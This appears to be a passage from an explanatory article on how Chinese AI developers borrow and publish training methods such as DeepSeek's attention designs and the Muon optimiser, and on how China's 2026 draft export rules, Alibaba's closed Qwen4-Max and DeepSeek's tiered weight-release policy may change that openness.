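The evidence that Mistral Large 3 borrowed DeepSeek's V3 design comes from the released files rather than a paper. The model has nearly the same layout as V3, with half as many experts, each about twice as large, and popular software runs it with code written for DeepSeek's model. Mistral said at launch that it trained the mixture-of-experts model from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which is compatible with borrowing the design because an architecture contains no trained weights.

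In its report on GLM-5, Z.ai credits DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small indexer picks the tokens that the main attention reads. Like DeepSeek, Z.ai added it to a model it had already trained with full attention. Z.ai needed about 20 billion tokens to adapt its model, whereas DeepSeek had used 944 billion. The two companies started from different models, so not all of the difference is due to DeepSeek's paper, but Z.ai did start with a design that DeepSeek had already shown to work at full size.

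### Muon, from a blog post to trillion-parameter models

The usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the adjustment of each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed in late 2024, works on a whole matrix of weights at once. An adjustment to a matrix can be split into independent directions, some much stronger than others. Muon makes them all about equally strong, which gives rare but useful directions more influence on training.

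Jordan described Muon in a blog post and tested it in a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible. It wasn't obvious that Muon would work in a large model. In February 2025, Moonshot published a study of a modified version that also gradually shrinks the weights and keeps the size of updates consistent between matrices of different shapes. Moonshot estimated that this version needed about 52% of the computing that AdamW needed to reach the same loss. It tested the version on a model with 16 billion parameters and released the code.

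When Moonshot scaled up training for Kimi K2, some attention scores grew past 1,000 and threatened to make training unstable. Moonshot responded by shrinking the query and key weights in any head whose largest score exceeded 100. If the largest score is 400, for instance, halving both sets of weights brings it down to 100. Moonshot then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any loss spikes.

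Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek adopted it for V4. Such borrowing still takes a capable team. Muon and latent attention were both public, but Z.ai had to discover for itself, while working on GLM-5, that they didn't combine well. Latent attention trained with Muon did worse in Z.ai's tests than the older grouped-query attention, until Z.ai applied Muon separately to each attention head's part of each matrix.

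### Do closed laboratories use these methods?

They very probably read the papers. Shortly after R1 came out, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was still digesting several novel things DeepSeek had done and hoped to implement some of its advances. In the best-documented case of a company learning from a much smaller one, Meta's researchers used MiniMax's work on reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show what Meta used to train Muse Spark.

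Outsiders can do little more than infer whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use published methods. Amodei expected American labs to use DeepSeek's efficiency improvements, but he didn't say that Anthropic had done so. Jordan joined OpenAI around the time he published Muon, so OpenAI has the expertise, but whether it trains its main models with Muon is not public.

The open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 use grouped-query attention, even though DeepSeek had published multi-head latent attention fifteen months earlier. This is only mild evidence against quick adoption, because OpenAI may have had something better in its private models or may have chosen a design that existing software already ran well.

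### Why followers publish

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his reasons for publishing in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He argued that secrecy protects a company only temporarily when technology is changing quickly, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and the know-how they build up together. In his view, the company lost nothing important by publishing, while its engineers had the satisfaction of seeing others follow their work and the company earned respect that helped it attract people. He also said that China should contribute to new technology as its economy grew, after decades of benefiting from other countries' inventions.

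*Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek* gives a more general reason, the company's commitment to an open-source approach and "technological inclusivity". Such statements are easy to make. Liang's account is more convincing because it fits what DeepSeek did. The company published useful details of its methods, including failures, when it could have released only the weights.

Openness also attracts users. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gained trust by making their weights and architectures public, and that they gave up revenue in return for worldwide adoption and a recognised brand. They lose revenue mainly by releasing the weights, since any cloud company can run a downloaded model and sell access to it. Publishing a paper on attention mechanisms takes customers away less directly.

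These motives depend partly on the developer being behind. A developer with few foreign customers has much to gain from attention and little to lose if a richer rival copies its method. As it catches up, its improvements become worth more to competitors, and it has more sales to protect. The recruitment motive may last longer.

### Open weights often come without a recipe

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) points out that open weights don't necessarily come with access to the training data. The weight files also don't show which experiments failed or how the developer changed the learning rate during the run.

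Even DeepSeek withholds its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company no point for explaining how it acquires data. DeepSeek says it used web pages and e-books for V3's base model, and elsewhere mentions public information and data licensed from third parties, but that isn't enough to rebuild the dataset. Later developers can reproduce much of DeepSeek's architecture and reinforcement learning, but they have to assemble trillions of tokens of pretraining text without its list of sources.

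A company can also publish a full account of its method while keeping the weights private, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. This matters because most of the restrictions that appeared in late 2026 concern weights more directly than papers.

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. According to ChinaTalk, the draft would prohibit exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The ministries opened the draft for comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of all 40 immediately. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this interim requirement.

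Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, counts 23 AI technologies among the 40. The outright bans include AI with powerful hacking abilities. Frontier models would need a licence if they met any one of three conditions:

- at least two trillion parameters
- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- a place in the top ten of a Chinese or international leaderboard

DeepSeek-V3 would have been far below the first two limits. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, its training took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold. Only the leaderboard condition could have applied to it, and that condition is hard to plan for because a developer learns a model's rank after people have tried it.

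Reports differ on whether these conditions apply together or separately. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) connects the size and ranking limits to models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Colville and Shivam list such models as a separate category. A huge model trained only on ordinary web text might escape the rules on the first reading, but would be covered because of its size on the second.

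Licensed technology would include architecture designs and techniques for improving training, as well as weights and source code, so the draft could also affect whether companies publish their methods. The Straits Times reports that research already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source AI could get automatic licences. The exemption would cover DeepSeek's existing papers, but it is less clear whether it would cover the first publication of a new method, which isn't yet public.

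Colville says the main question is whether the system would mainly add paperwork or become a new means of control. The ministry presents the rules as narrow and cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. According to Shivam, it also said the restrictions would not cover access to certain AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If the final rules keep that exemption, selling access will be simpler than releasing weights, even if the ministry grants licences easily.

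Beijing had tolerated very capable open models until then. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and evidently did not consider their risks unacceptable. Open releases had also brought Chinese technology into use worldwide, which gives the government a reason to keep licensing easy.

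### Alibaba keeps its flagship closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing its weights. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which exceeds the draft's size limit. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025, so the break from earlier Qwen flagships is less sharp than *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) suggests. The company has long released smaller models while selling access to some of its largest.

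On 4 December, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared alongside news that Alibaba had again opened a model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters. Other developers may learn a good deal about the Qwen4 architecture from it. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) found no technical report or model card for the flagship soon after launch, so Alibaba had withheld its detailed method as well as its weights.

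The export proposal may have influenced Alibaba's decision, but Alibaba may also have wanted to earn money from a costly model. The journalists Ding and Anderson describe the decision as one of several moves to limit the misuse of Chinese models. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models, and Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3 openly. Z.ai's reviews took place in August, two months before the export proposal, so concern about misuse was already affecting releases.

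### What DeepSeek's policy restricts

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. For each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the frontier. Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, describes the three levels:

| Level | Risk in a given area | Condition for releasing the weights |
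|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight reference model | DeepSeek may release them after its risk assessment |
| L2 | at or above that model, but below the frontier reference | further risk analysis, stricter safeguards, tests without outside filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | at or above the frontier reference | DeepSeek must document a safety margin below its limit for unacceptable risk |

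L3 is therefore a conditional ban. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek had not closed any particular model, and that approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's website doesn't authorise the company to release the weights. Before opening a model, DeepSeek has to test it without the filters that protect its own service, because people who download the weights can run the model without those filters.

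A developer that wants to lead the open-weight field will often reach L2, since a better model may also be better at hacking than the strongest open one. If a competitor releases a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek's next release may drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek also judges its own safety margins. Liu (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and several of the company's teams, and can invite outside experts. She questions whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

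DeepSeek's policy applies to the release of weights and to the services DeepSeek runs. Zhidongxi's detailed account describes no risk test for papers. According to that account, DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report "where appropriate". These documents are to cover the architecture, the number of parameters and the training data in general terms. The phrase "where appropriate" allows DeepSeek to stop publishing detailed methods, but the policy doesn't require it to.

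DeepSeek could withhold a dangerous model's weights and still explain how it trained the model. The safety case for withholding methods is weaker because a hacker can't run a paper as they could run the model. Companies are more likely to hold back papers for commercial reasons or because of the export rules' wording on architecture and training technology. Followers will probably keep publishing methods for a while, especially for their smaller models, but Qwen4-Max shows that a company can already sell a flagship model without publishing a detailed report.
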